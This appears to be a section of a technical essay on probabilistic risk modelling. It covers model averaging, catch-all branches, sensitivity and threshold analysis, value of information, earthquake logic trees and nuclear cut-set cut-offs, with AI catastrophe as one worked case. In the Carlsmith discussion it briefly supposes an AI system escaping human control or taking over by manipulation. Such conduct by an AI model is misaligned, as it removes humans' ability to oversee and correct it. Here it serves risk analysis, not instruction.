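A low estimate cannot cancel a high one unless the low estimate gets nearly all the weight. Someone who is 90% sure that the reassuring model is right should still act as if the risk were about 1%.

Averaging models gives too much power to anybody with an alarming model if every model gets an equal weight. A made-up number does not deserve a weight of 50%, or even 1%. Equal weighting also makes the average depend on how the analyst counts the models. If a second team publishes a slight variation of the 10% model, three equal weights raise the average from 5% to 6.7%, although nobody has learned anything. The analyst can avoid this by having the two similar models share a single weight, just as splitting a branch should leave its total probability unchanged.

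### Weights without outcome data

Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper on AI risk models describes *Bayesian model averaging*, which weights each model by how well it has predicted past outcomes. The method has produced well-calibrated probabilities in weather forecasting. No comparable record of outcomes exists for global catastrophes, and the purpose of the models is to help prevent the events that would create one.

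The absence of catastrophe is evidence against pessimistic models, but it accumulates slowly. Suppose the 10% and 0.001% in the table are risks per decade and the models start with equal weights. After one decade without a catastrophe, the pessimistic model's weight falls only from 50% to 47%. Its weight would take 44 such decades to fall below 1%.

Smaller events can help us tell much sooner which model is better. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters match what happens. If the pessimistic model gives an 80% chance of a serious near miss within a year and the optimistic one gives 10%, a year without a near miss would cut the pessimistic model's weight from 50% to 18% and the average risk from 5% to 1.8%. It would take about 14 decades without a catastrophe to lower them as much. This check helps only if the near misses and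 the catastrophe have the same causes, and if somebody would notice and report the near misses.

Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. For example, researchers can run a randomised trial to measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete a task, then compare the result with the model's figure for that step. They also propose checks on internal quality, such as whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. Failing one of these checks is a reason to reject a model. A model that passes is less vulnerable to errors in its inputs, but it could still be wrong about the world, so passing is only a weak reason to trust it.

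These methods can justify rough weights. They may show that one model deserves more weight than another, but they can rarely distinguish a weight of 99% from one of 99.9%. In the table, that difference changes the answer by a factor of nine, so an analyst with only rough weights should report the average under several sets of weights.

Sometimes the weights do not matter. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safety measure above another. They therefore see having different models as an advantage. Agreement between the models' results is reassuring to the extent that their assumptions differ, and disagreement shows which assumptions need examining.

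### Two rebuilt versions of Carlsmith's model

Work on Carlsmith's argument shows how much changing a model's structure can matter. Froolow, who had simulated the argument's six steps with answers from his survey, later rebuilt them as a race. In the original version, AI either passes every step to catastrophe or stops at one of them, and the timing makes no difference. In the new version, every step takes time, and an AI catastrophe happens only if it comes before researchers completely solve the problem of making AI safe and before some other disaster.

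In the survey, the median dates for catastrophe were between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for the solution was 2060. Comparing only these medians misses the chance that the solution comes first, because both dates are uncertain. If each had a standard deviation of 15 years and the two were unrelated, a solution expected in 2060 would arrive before a catastrophe expected in 2055 about 41% of the time.

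When Froolow kept each step's probability fixed at the survey average and varied only the dates, the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time to find a solution.

The result shows that timing can matter, but 6.7% is not clearly a better estimate than 9.8%. Some of the missing risk moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so humanity's total risk fell by less than the risk from AI did. The survey's respondents may also have allowed for a timely solution when they judged how hard safe AI would be to build, in which case including the race counts that solution twice. Froolow treats the solution as a single event that removes all the risk, which he admits is probably unrealistic. He claims only that his model suits questions with a deadline, not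 that it is better than Carlsmith's in general.

A separate group of modellers turned the six premises into an interactive online tool. Users enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and then decide how much weight to give the result compared with an *outside view*, which judges a claim by the record of similar claims. The group lists five considerations of this kind:

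- More intelligent species have often displaced others.
- Past predictions of the end of the world have often been wrong.
- It would be surprising if this century were the most important in history.
- Long-range forecasts that nobody can test along the way have a poor record.
- People often overestimate the effects of new technology.

The first suggests a high risk and the other four mostly suggest a low one. If the premises give 5% and the outside view gives 1%, weighting the premises three to one gives 4%, and weighting the two equally gives 3%. Participants at a workshop on the tool recommended equal weights, which give the outside view more weight than the modellers had given it.

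Including these considerations is sensible because a detailed argument can be wrong in ways that cannot be seen from its premises. But the tool cannot determine which past cases are similar enough to count, and users have to use their judgement to turn each consideration into a number. Many people will already have lowered their answers to the premises because they distrust predictions of doom. Averaging those answers with an outside view would count the same doubt twice.

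As in Froolow's simulation, more uncertainty about each premise lowered the median risk, here from 5% to about 0.75%, but hardly changed the mean. If survival required six successes instead, the same uncertainty would raise the median risk. The direction of this effect depends on how the argument is set up, so it cannot be a discovery about AI, which is another reason to use the mean. The modellers proposed comparing Carlsmith's model with one in which survival requires several successes and with a shorter one that merges some of his steps, but their tool contained only Carlsmith's.

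### Missing scenarios and the catch-all branch

Participants at the workshop on the tool also thought that some routes to catastrophe did not fit Carlsmith's premises well. For example, people might hand power to AI systems gradually and legally, or a system might take over by manipulation, without first causing $1 trillion of damage.

A *catch-all branch* gives a probability to every route that the analyst has not listed. If the listed routes do not overlap:

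P(catastrophe) = P(listed routes) + P(catch-all)

Leaving out the catch-all for unlisted routes gives them a probability of zero, which assumes that the list is complete. The 6% total in the invented example with 22 routes relies on this assumption. Adding a 1% catch-all would raise the total to 7%, but the effect on expected deaths depends on how deadly the unlisted routes are. The catch-all would add 10 million to the 130 million expected deaths if each unlisted route killed 1 billion people, and 80 million if each killed 8 billion.

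Ord's table in *The Precipice* includes a catch-all branch for unforeseen human-caused risks, which he puts at 1 in 30. That is more than a sixth of the sum of his estimates and 33 times his figure for nuclear war. A large catch-all is at least reasonable for a century of rapid technological change, since anyone listing human-made threats to civilisation in 1930 would have missed nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

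An analyst can estimate the size of the catch-all by checking how well earlier lists did. If an old list covered 16 of the 20 serious incidents that followed, the analyst might guess that the present list covers 80% of the risk. If the listed routes add up to 6%, the total would then be 7.5% and the catch-all 1.5%. This estimate is rough, because the routes to a global catastrophe may be harder to foresee than those to ordinary incidents. It is still better than guessing by intuition, because people moved so little probability to "other" when causes were removed from the car's fault tree.

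Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on the risk from AI, because they model a small selection of scenarios. Even in cybersecurity, where analysts have good catalogues of attacks, coverage is partial, and they have no objective test for whether a list is long enough.

The sum over listed routes is a lower bound on the total risk only if the estimates for those routes are not too high. They may be too high because a model can leave out safeguards as well as dangers. As Jackson and colleagues note, most models show a single attack against a fixed defence, although real defenders adapt. If a model lists routes that carry half of the total risk but overestimates each one threefold, its total is 50% too high. Analysts should therefore look for missing defences as hard as they look for missing threats.

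Adding detail does not always solve either problem. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs of inputs that might depend on each other, and a model with 10 inputs has 45. Most current AI risk models treat all their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Participants in their workshop doubted that the available data could support very detailed models, and warned that extra detail may make a result look more accurate without making it so. Splitting a route is worthwhile when there is separate evidence about its parts. Otherwise, a single branch with a wide range is simpler and no less accurate.

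How complete a model must be also depends on its use. A lower bound may be enough to show that a risk deserves attention, or that one safety measure addresses more of it than another. A regulator checking that the risk is below some limit needs an upper bound. If the limit is 1% and the listed routes come to 0.6%, the system passes only if the catch-all is no more than 0.4%, and the developer has to justify that figure.

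## Which inputs does the conclusion depend on?

A regulator checking a system against a limit may find that the verdict depends on a single input, such as the catch-all branch. *Sensitivity analysis* is a way to look for such inputs by measuring how the result changes when inputs or assumptions change. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from *uncertainty analysis*, which measures only how uncertain the result is. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% was an uncertainty analysis, so it did not show which of his premises contributed most to the width of the range.

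### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. In the invented example with 22 routes, halving the probability of any one step in route A halves the probability of the whole route, so the total falls from 6% to 4%. Halving the probability of route B lowers the total by only half a percentage point, as does halving all the C routes together. But halving the C routes has the largest effect on expected deaths, reducing them by 40 million, compared with 20 million for route A and 5 million for route B.

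Halving cannot rank the steps within route A, because it has the same effect on each of them. The steps differ only in how uncertain they are, so a useful test moves each input across its own plausible range. The analyst sets every input to a baseline value, moves one of them to a low value and then a high one, and records the difference:

swing = | result with the input high − result with the input low |

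After repeating this for every input, the analyst draws each swing as a horizontal bar and puts the longest at the top. The chart narrows towards the bottom, so people call it a *tornado diagram*.

For example, Carlsmith's own estimates for his six premises multiply to 5.1%. The table replaces one estimate at a time with the superforecasters' final median and lists the largest changes first.

| Premise changed | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | New total |
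|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 4. Large-scale damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |
| 3. Difficulty of building safe systems | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Their overall estimate was much lower because of the last three, mainly because they doubted that damage from AI would grow into the disempowerment of humanity. That doubt is the best place to start in trying to settle the disagreement.

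### Uncertainty along a chain

For a chain of independent steps, logarithms give a quick way to divide up the uncertainty. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add:

Var(ln P) = Var(ln p₁) + Var(ln p₂) + … + Var(ln pₙ)

Suppose an error of one standard deviation in each of three steps multiplies or divides the estimate by 2, 3 and 10 respectively.

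| Typical error | Logarithm | Square | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 7% |
| Factor of 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 17% |
| Factor of 10 | 2.30 | 5.30 | 76% |

The estimate from the whole chain is typically wrong by a factor of about 14. Learning the exact value of the first step would reduce this only to 13, while learning the third would reduce it to 3.7. Each step's uncertainty is squared before being added to the others, so the most uncertain step dominates the total. Improving the other steps therefore achieves little until that one is narrowed.

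The method has two limits. A step with a probability of 0.5 cannot be ten times more likely, so a factor-of-10 error in both directions makes sense only for small probabilities. Also, on a log scale, a fall from 1% to 0.1% is the same size as a rise from 1% to 10%, although the rise changes the expected loss ten times as much.

### What one-at-a-time tests miss

In the table of Carlsmith's premises, the six changes, each made separately, lower the estimate by a total of about 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 5.1% gives −1.4%, which is impossible. Making all six changes together gives 0.2%. The separate effects can't be added because of *interactions*, which occur when the effect of changing two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Chains always have interactions, because a change in one step matters less when another step is already unlikely.

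Varying one input at a time also misses cases where a common cause shifts several inputs together. Suppose the probability of each step in route A could be 20% higher or lower. If only one step changes, the route's probability ranges from 3.2% to 4.8%. If a common cause moves all three steps in the same direction, it ranges from 2.0% to 6.9%.

A *Bayesian network* can allow for such shifts. It is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events whose arrows point to it. As Jackson and colleagues explain, it can represent links that simpler models leave out, though experts then have to supply many more conditional probabilities. An analyst can also add the common cause to an ordinary model as one more input and include it in the tornado diagram.

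Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much a test misses when it changes only one input at a time. If a model has three inputs, every combination of their values is a point in a cube. Starting from the centre, the test can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points tested lie within a sphere that fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the rest is never tested.

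That figure does not measure how wrong the resulting ranking will be. Testing inputs one at a time is enough if their effects add up, as in a linear model, but a model of catastrophic risk that multiplies long chains of inputs is far from linear.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers and found that many had failed to explore the range of the inputs properly. They suggest several reasons why modellers still change only one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, since only that input can have caused the change, and a model is less likely to crash when its inputs stay close to familiar values. Changing all the inputs at once may also produce an embarrassingly wide range of results.

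### Dividing up the variance

*Global* sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together, often with a Monte Carlo simulation. One common version then divides the variance of the result among the inputs. The *first-order Sobol index* of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance of the result Y that the input explains alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate it, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at each possible value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and measures how much these averages vary. The *total Sobol index* also includes every interaction that involves the input. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs:

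Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

In a chain of two independent steps, for example, the first step's probability might be equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, and the second's equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The four possible products are 3%, 9%, 5% and 15%, with a mean of 8% and a variance of 0.0021. If the first step is 0.3, the average product is 6%, and if it is 0.5, the average is 10%. The variance of these two averages is 0.0004, or 19% of the total. The same calculation for the second step gives 0.0016, or 76%. The remaining 5% comes from the interaction between the two steps.

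| | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 19% | 24% | 21% |
| Second step | 76% | 81% | 79% |
| Sum | 95% | 105% | 100% |

The first-order indices leave the interaction out, while the total indices count it twice. *Shapley effects*, which use a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, split it equally. If the inputs are independent, the Shapley effect of each input is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it is part of.

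Sobol indices are much harder to interpret when the inputs are dependent. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give an extreme case in which the result equals X₁, and a second quantity, X₂, is correlated with X₁ but plays no part in the model. If both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.8, the first-order indices are 100% for X₁ and 64% for X₂, which add up to 164% of the variance. The total indices are 36% and 0%.

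The Shapley effect solves this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes:

Shᵢ = average over all orders of [share explained with Xᵢ added − share explained before]

If X₁ comes first, it explains 100% and X₂ adds nothing. If X₂ comes first, it explains 64% and X₁ adds the other 36%. The averages over the two orders are 68% for X₁ and 32% for X₂.

The shares again add up to 100%, but X₂ gets almost a third of the variance even though it doesn't affect the result. Learning its value would help a forecaster predict the result, but a large Shapley effect does not prove that a policy aimed at that input would reduce the risk. Iooss and Prieur recommend the measure mainly for finding inputs that an analyst can safely hold constant, since an effect close to zero means that an input contributes little either directly or through its links with others.

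### How far an input must move

Variance shares describe the estimate, but a decision usually depends on whether the estimate is above or below a threshold. *Threshold analysis* works backwards from that threshold to find how far each input would have to move to change the recommended action.

Suppose a government will cancel a safety programme if the total in the invented example is below some limit. The table shows how far the estimate for each route would have to fall, with everything else unchanged, for that to happen.

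| Route | Limit of 4.5% for the total probability | Limit of 100 million expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | Down by 37.5% | Down by 75% |
| Route B | Cannot change the decision | Cannot change the decision |
| All C routes | Cannot change the decision | Down by 37.5% |

The total would still be 5% if route B had a probability of zero, so a government that uses the first limit has no reason to argue about whether route B's probability is 1% or 0.3%. A government that uses the second limit should pay most attention to the C routes. Route A's probability would fall by 37.5% if one step's probability were lowered by that proportion, or if a common cause lowered all three by about 15% each. Testing one step at a time would miss the common cause and make the decision look safer than it is.

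The same method applies to the disagreement over Carlsmith's premises. If someone would act on any risk above 1%, the superforecasters' figure for premise 5 is the only one of the six that reverses the decision on its own.

### The value of finding out

Threshold analysis shows that an input could change a decision, but not how likely that is or how much a better decision would gain. The *value of information* includes both. According to *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012), it is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn an uncertain quantity before choosing. For an input Xᵢ:

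value of information = expected result of choosing after learning Xᵢ − expected result of choosing now

The expected value of information is never negative for someone who is free to ignore the information, and it is zero if every possible answer leads to the same choice.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures in the invented example, which has 130 million expected deaths. The first would cut the risk from every route by 20%. The second would cut it by either 10% or 40%, with equal chance. The first would prevent 26 million expected deaths and the second an average of 32.5 million, so the government should choose the second. If it could find out beforehand how well the second measure works, it would switch to the first if the answer was 10%. With that information, it would prevent either 26 million or 52 million expected deaths, with equal chance. The average is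 39 million, which is 6.5 million more than it would prevent without the information.

Suppose the total probability of catastrophe is also uncertain, equally likely to be 1% or 11%, with each route keeping the same share of the total. This uncertainty accounts for all the variance in the estimated risk before the government acts. But learning which probability is correct would be worth nothing here, because the same measure is better in both cases. It would become valuable if the government could also choose to do nothing and save the money.

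*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes Switzerland's choice among three possible underground sites for nuclear waste. Experts assessed the chance that erosion would expose the waste at each site within a million years. An uncertain factor could change that chance a great deal without changing which site is best, so a factor with a smaller effect might deserve further research first if it were more likely to change the ranking.

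They also work through a choice between three systems of protection against an extreme load, such as a flood:

| System | Cost | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €13 million | €5.31 million | €18.31 million |
| 2 | €15 million | €0.84 million | €15.84 million |
| 3 | €17 million | €0.12 million | €17.12 million |

System 2 is the best choice. The strength of system 3 is uncertain, but finding out more about it would not change the choice. Even if system 3 prevented all damage, it would still cost €17 million, which is more than the total for system 2.

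Straub and colleagues stress that the value of information has an absolute meaning. A value of €5,000 helps decision-makers judge how much to spend on research, unlike a variance share of 70%. The formula gives an upper limit on what a study is worth, since real studies rarely remove all the uncertainty about an input. It also helps little with pure chance, such as the height of the worst flood in the coming decades, because nobody can learn that before choosing. Research can only improve estimates of how often floods of each height occur, or of how strong a flood wall is.

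For catastrophic risks, the calculation depends on the same uncertain probabilities it is supposed to help improve. A rough version is still useful for comparing research projects, because the analyst has to name the decision that each project might change.

### Trimming an earthquake forecast

Porter, Field and Milner (2012), in *Trimming the UCERF2 Hazard Logic Tree*, used a tornado diagram to simplify the second Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF2). The forecast had a *logic tree*, in which each fork is a question about how to build the model and the branches are rival answers with weights. Its nine questions gave 480 combinations of answers. Pairing each combination with each of four equations for the strength of shaking gave 1,920 complete versions of the model.

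For each version, they calculated the average yearly cost of repairing earthquake damage to California's wood-framed, single-family houses, which would cost about $1.6 trillion to replace. The results ranged from $0.64 billion to $2.05 billion, with a weighted mean of $1.21 billion. They used the middle-ranked version as a baseline and changed one answer at a time.

| Modelling question | Swing in yearly cost |
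|---|---|
| How the chance of an earthquake varies over time | $0.57 billion |
| Which equation predicts the shaking | $0.30 billion |
| How magnitude depends on the area that ruptures | $0.20 billion |
| Whether the most active faults break in fixed segments | $0.11 billion |
| Four other questions | $0.01 to $0.05 billion each |

Keeping all the answers to the first three questions and fixing every other question at a single answer left 40 versions. The mean fell slightly, from $1.21 billion to $1.17 billion, and the standard deviation stayed at 25% of the mean. When the first three questions were fixed and the others varied, the standard deviation was only 2.4% of the mean, so the other questions accounted for roughly 1% of the variance.

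The ranking changed little when the researchers used a different baseline, other estimates of how easily buildings are damaged, or a portfolio of nearly all the state's buildings. Their figures only partly support their view that the interactions were weak, which they based on the most extreme of the 1,920 results being close to the ends of the diagram's bars. Changing one input at a time gave results from $0.76 billion to $1.51 billion, about half the width of the full range. The diagram identified the inputs that matter most but understated how much they could change the estimate in combination.

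Confirming that 40 results were enough also required calculating all 1,920. The smaller model saves work for later users, who can run it on other groups of buildings.

The researchers later developed a method that removes one question at a time and checks the whole distribution of results after each removal. *Trimming a hazard logic tree with a new model-order-reduction technique* (2017) used this method to reduce a newer forecast from 57,600 versions to 60. In *Trimming the UCERF3-TD Logic Tree* (2024), Porter, Milner and Field applied it to rare, large losses instead of the yearly average, and required the mean and the relative spread to stay within 5% of the full model's. They needed only 15 of 172,800 versions for the loss with a 1 in 250 chance of being exceeded in a year, and 600 for the loss with a 1 in 100 chance.

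The inputs that could be fixed at a single value depended on the loss being measured. The total rate of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more could be fixed for every rare loss studied, but not for the average yearly loss. An analyst who simplifies a model for one purpose therefore has to check again which inputs can be fixed before using it for another.

A sensitivity analysis can rank only the inputs that are in the model. Field, Milner and Porter (2020), in *Assessing the value of removing earthquake-hazard-related epistemic uncertainties*, estimated how much resolving each uncertainty would improve a forecast of California's average yearly loss, which they put at $3.94 billion. They noted that the tendency of earthquakes to cluster, which they had not ranked, could matter much more than any of the uncertainties on their list.

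### Fixing an input and deleting a route

Each of the 40 versions kept from the original 1,920 is a complete forecast for California. For example, one question was whether certain smaller faults could rupture together in larger earthquakes. All 40 versions use the same answer, but they still include those faults and the damage they cause. Deleting the faults would have set that damage to zero.

The branches of a logic tree are rival descriptions of the same hazard, whereas the routes in a scenario tree are different ways the disaster could happen. An analyst who removes a branch redistributes its weight among the remaining branches, but removing a route subtracts its probability and expected loss from the total.

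An analyst can fix a step at its mean without changing the expected loss if the step is independent of the rest of the chain.

A route can also be important without contributing any uncertainty. If we knew the exact probability and death toll of the C routes, their Sobol indices and Shapley effects would all be zero. An analyst could treat both numbers as constants and do no more research on them, but deleting the C routes would still remove more than 60% of the expected loss.

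## When can a branch be left out without changing the conclusion?

Deleting the C routes would remove most of the expected loss, but it would not change every decision. A government that acts whenever the total probability is above 3% would still act if it counted only routes A and B. Whether an analyst can safely drop a branch depends on the decision as well as the size of the branch.

### A test for dropping branches

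Let R be the total for the branches an analyst keeps, U an upper limit on the combined total of the dropped branches, and T the decision threshold. The full total is then between R and R + U.

- If R is above T, the dropped branches cannot change the conclusion, because adding them back can only raise the total.
- If R is below T, the analyst can drop the branches if U is smaller than the gap, T − R. Even the highest possible total is then below the threshold.

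R + U is still an upper limit if the routes overlap, because adding their probabilities then overstates the total.

In the invented example, routes A and B total 5%. The best estimate for each C route is 0.05%, or 1% for all twenty. Suppose the evidence cannot rule out 0.5% for each, or 10% together. The table shows whether a government would act at four thresholds.

| Threshold | C routes dropped (total 5%) | C routes at best estimate (total 6%) | C routes at upper limit (total 15%) |
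|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Act | Act | Act |
| 5.5% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| 8% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |
| 16% | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |

The analyst can safely drop the C routes only if the threshold is 3% or 16%. At 5.5%, even their best estimate reverses the decision. At 8%, the C routes fail the test, although dropping them would seem harmless based on the best estimate alone.

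The decision depends on the mean, as with any uncertain probability, so failing the test does not mean that the government should act. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each C route has a probability of 0.05% and a 10% chance that each has 0.5%. The mean is 0.095% for each route and 1.9% for all twenty, so the total is 6.9%, still below 8%. An upper limit is useful because it is often easier to justify than a mean. The mean cannot exceed it, so branches that pass the test need no further study.

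The analyst has to test the dropped branches as a set. If we knew that each of the twenty C routes had a probability of exactly 0.05%, any one of them could be left out at the 5.5% threshold, where the gap is 0.5 percentage points. Together they add up to 1%, twice the gap, so leaving them all out could change the conclusion.

Adding up separate upper limits can be too cautious, because routes with unrelated causes are unlikely to all be at their highest values. But a common cause could make them all that high, so the analyst needs a reason to use a figure lower than the sum. One good reason is that all the routes depend on the same step. If every C route required a technology that has at most a 2% chance of being invented, the group's total probability could not exceed 2%, however many routes it contained. The group would then pass the test at a threshold of 8%.

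The analyst needs an upper limit on the loss as well as the probability when the conclusion is about expected deaths. Routes A and B account for 50 million expected deaths. The C routes add 80 million by the best estimate, but 800 million at the upper limit.

A choice between two policies needs a slightly different test. Branches can be left out only if they could not change the difference between the two policies by enough to reverse their ranking. Suppose one safety measure would halve the probability of route A, and another, at the same cost, would halve the probability of every C route. The second would prevent twice as many expected deaths, but an analyst who had left out the C routes would find no benefit from it.

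All these tests rely on R being accurate. If route A really had a probability of 1.5%, routes A and B would add up to 2.5%, and whether the total was above 3% would depend on the C routes.

An omitted contributor can turn out to be large, as the form of lithium missing from the Castle Bravo model did.

### Cut sets and cut-offs in reactor studies

Analysts of nuclear power plants routinely drop branches because their models contain too many for a computer to list. They work with *minimal cut sets*, which are combinations of failures that would cause an accident, but would no longer do so if any one of the failures were removed.

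Knudsen, Smith and Calley (2022), in *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models*, give a small example, simplified here. An accident happens if two safety systems both fail. The first system fails if part 1 fails, or if parts 2 and 3 both fail. The second fails if part 4 fails, or if parts 5 and 6 both fail. Pairing each way of losing the first system with each way of losing the second gives four minimal cut sets. If each part has an independent 1% chance of failing, their probabilities are:

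| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Parts 1 and 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Parts 1, 5 and 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| Parts 2, 3 and 4 | 1 in 1 million |
| Parts 2, 3, 5 and 6 | 1 in 100 million |

The program multiplies the failure probabilities within each cut set, discards any set below the cut-off and adds up the rest. A cut-off of 1 in 10 million would remove only the last set, which contributes about 0.01% of the total. In a whole-plant model, the same procedure can start from tens of thousands of possible failures and produce hundreds of thousands of minimal cut sets, according to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020).

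Cut-offs work well for reactors because the parts are reliable. If each part has a 1% chance of failing, every extra failure a combination needs makes it 100 times less likely, so combinations of many failures usually contribute little. This reasoning is much weaker for a chain of steps with probabilities near 50%, where each extra step only halves the chain's probability.

Analysts commonly choose a cut-off by lowering it until the total stops changing. Choi and Cho (2005), in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, did this for a fault tree with 677 possible failures:

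| Cut-off | Minimal cut sets kept | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 230 | 0.00024164 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,245 | 0.00024407 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12,201 | 0.00024420 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 51,321 | 0.00024420 |

The first 230 cut sets account for about 99% of the final total. That is close enough for most purposes, but if a regulator's limit were 0.000243, the plant would pass with the first cut-off and fail with the others.

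*Notes on Computational Uncertainties in Probabilistic Risk/Safety Assessment* (2018) describes the same exercise for models of one American and two European plants. In all three, very few cut sets accounted for most of the accident probability.

### Why a stable total is not proof

A total can stop changing before it is complete. Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, imagine an analyst who keeps a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and ignores a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each. The analyst's total is 10⁻⁶, but the ignored sets would add another 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is too low by a factor of eleven. Lowering the cut-off from just under 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁰ would not change the total, and an analyst who took that as a sign of completeness would leave out most of the probability.

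The models of real plants did not behave like this, but the only way to be sure about a new model is to put an upper limit on what the program has discarded. This limit is the U in the dismissal test, and a program can calculate it by keeping track of the discarded combinations. Kervegant, Limnios and colleagues (1992) developed such a limit for analysts who drop every cut set with more than a certain number of failures. Choi and Cho estimated the discarded part by simulating 100 million random combinations of failures. For the cut-off of 10⁻⁸, they put it at about 0.8% of the total, close to the 1% they found by lowering the cut-off.

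A fixed cut-off also makes the result depend on how finely the analyst has divided the model. *Notes on Computational Uncertainties* calls this the model refinement paradox. When an analyst replaces one failure with several more specific ones, a cut set above the cut-off can split into several that are all below it, and the program discards them. The larger model may also force the analyst to raise the cut-off to keep the calculation manageable. A more detailed model can therefore give a lower estimate of the same risk, and with enough detail the estimate would fall to zero. The C routes are discarded in the same way if the analyst lists them separately and uses a cut-off of 0.1%.

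### Limits on everything that is dropped

The remedy is to limit the combined size of the dropped items. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), sets such limits. They are percentages of a plant's *core damage frequency*, the average number of accidents per year that would damage the reactor core. An analyst may drop a sequence of events if it contributes less than 1% of the core damage frequency for that type of hazard and all the dropped sequences together contribute less than 5%. If they exceed 5%, the analyst has to lower the 1% limit. Drouin and colleagues explain that the combined limit stops people from splitting a sequence into pieces small enough to drop.

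The invented example shows why both limits are necessary. Each C route has about 0.8% of the total probability, which is below the first limit. Together the C routes have 17%, far above the second. If the analyst applied the limits to expected deaths instead, each C route would have 3% of the total and exceed even the first limit.

The dismissal test is still needed alongside the 5% limit, because that limit ignores the decision threshold. If an analyst drops 5% of the full total, the full total is about 5.3% higher than the remaining figure. That difference could matter if the plant is only just within a regulator's limit. When a result is close to the regulator's limit, Drouin and colleagues therefore ask for a more convincing case that the missing items are insignificant.

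### Screening hazards before modelling them

*Screening* keeps whole hazards, such as tornadoes or aircraft crashes, out of a model, whereas cut-offs remove combinations that are already in it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) jointly publish the standard that sets the detailed requirements for American plants. Drouin and colleagues drew on the 2009 edition. The current edition, *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), has a single set of screening criteria for all hazards and a separate part on screening and conservative analysis.

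Screening usually begins without numbers. An analyst can exclude avalanches at a nuclear plant in the middle of a desert, or a hazard that another part of the model already covers. Meeting design requirements is not enough to exclude a hazard, because a numerical estimate might still show a significant risk. The analyst also has to screen hazards separately for a reactor at full power and one that is shut down, since a hazard may be harmless in one state and dangerous in the other.

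If a hazard remains, the analyst can try three kinds of calculation, starting with the most pessimistic:

- A *bounding analysis* assumes the worst credible outcome and the highest credible frequency. For a fire, it might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out.
- A *conservative analysis* uses pessimistic values, but not the worst ones. It might give operators a high probability of making a mistake, while a bounding analysis would assume that they always make it.
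- A *realistic but limited analysis* uses best estimates and examines only as much detail as it needs to decide whether the hazard matters.

This order saves work because a hazard that is negligible even on the worst assumptions needs no further study. If the hazard is not negligible on those assumptions, the pessimistic estimate may still be usable as part of the total. But Drouin and colleagues warn against using such estimates to rank hazards, because they exaggerate some and can hide others that matter more.

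Drouin and colleagues give examples of numerical criteria for *initiating events*, the failures or disturbances that could start an accident. An analyst can drop an event that meets every condition in any one row:

| Frequency per year | Compared with core damage frequency from internal events | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Less than 10% | Core damage would also require at least two sets of safety equipment to fail independently |
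| Below 1 in 10 million | Less than 1% | The event does not damage the core directly, or break or bypass the containment building |
| Below 1 in 100 million | Any | None |

The frequency below which an event can be left out is up to 100 times higher for an event that leaves several safeguards intact than for one that defeats the containment directly. Unlike a 0.1% cut-off in the invented example, the rules therefore depend on consequences as well as probability.

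One criterion for leaving an external hazard such as flooding out of a nuclear plant's risk model is that a demonstrably conservative estimate puts the frequency of core damage from it below 1 in 1 million per year. That estimate is usually for the severe flood that engineers used when designing the plant, so the analyst must also check smaller and more common floods. If a once-in-100-years flood could cause too much risk, floods have to stay in the model.

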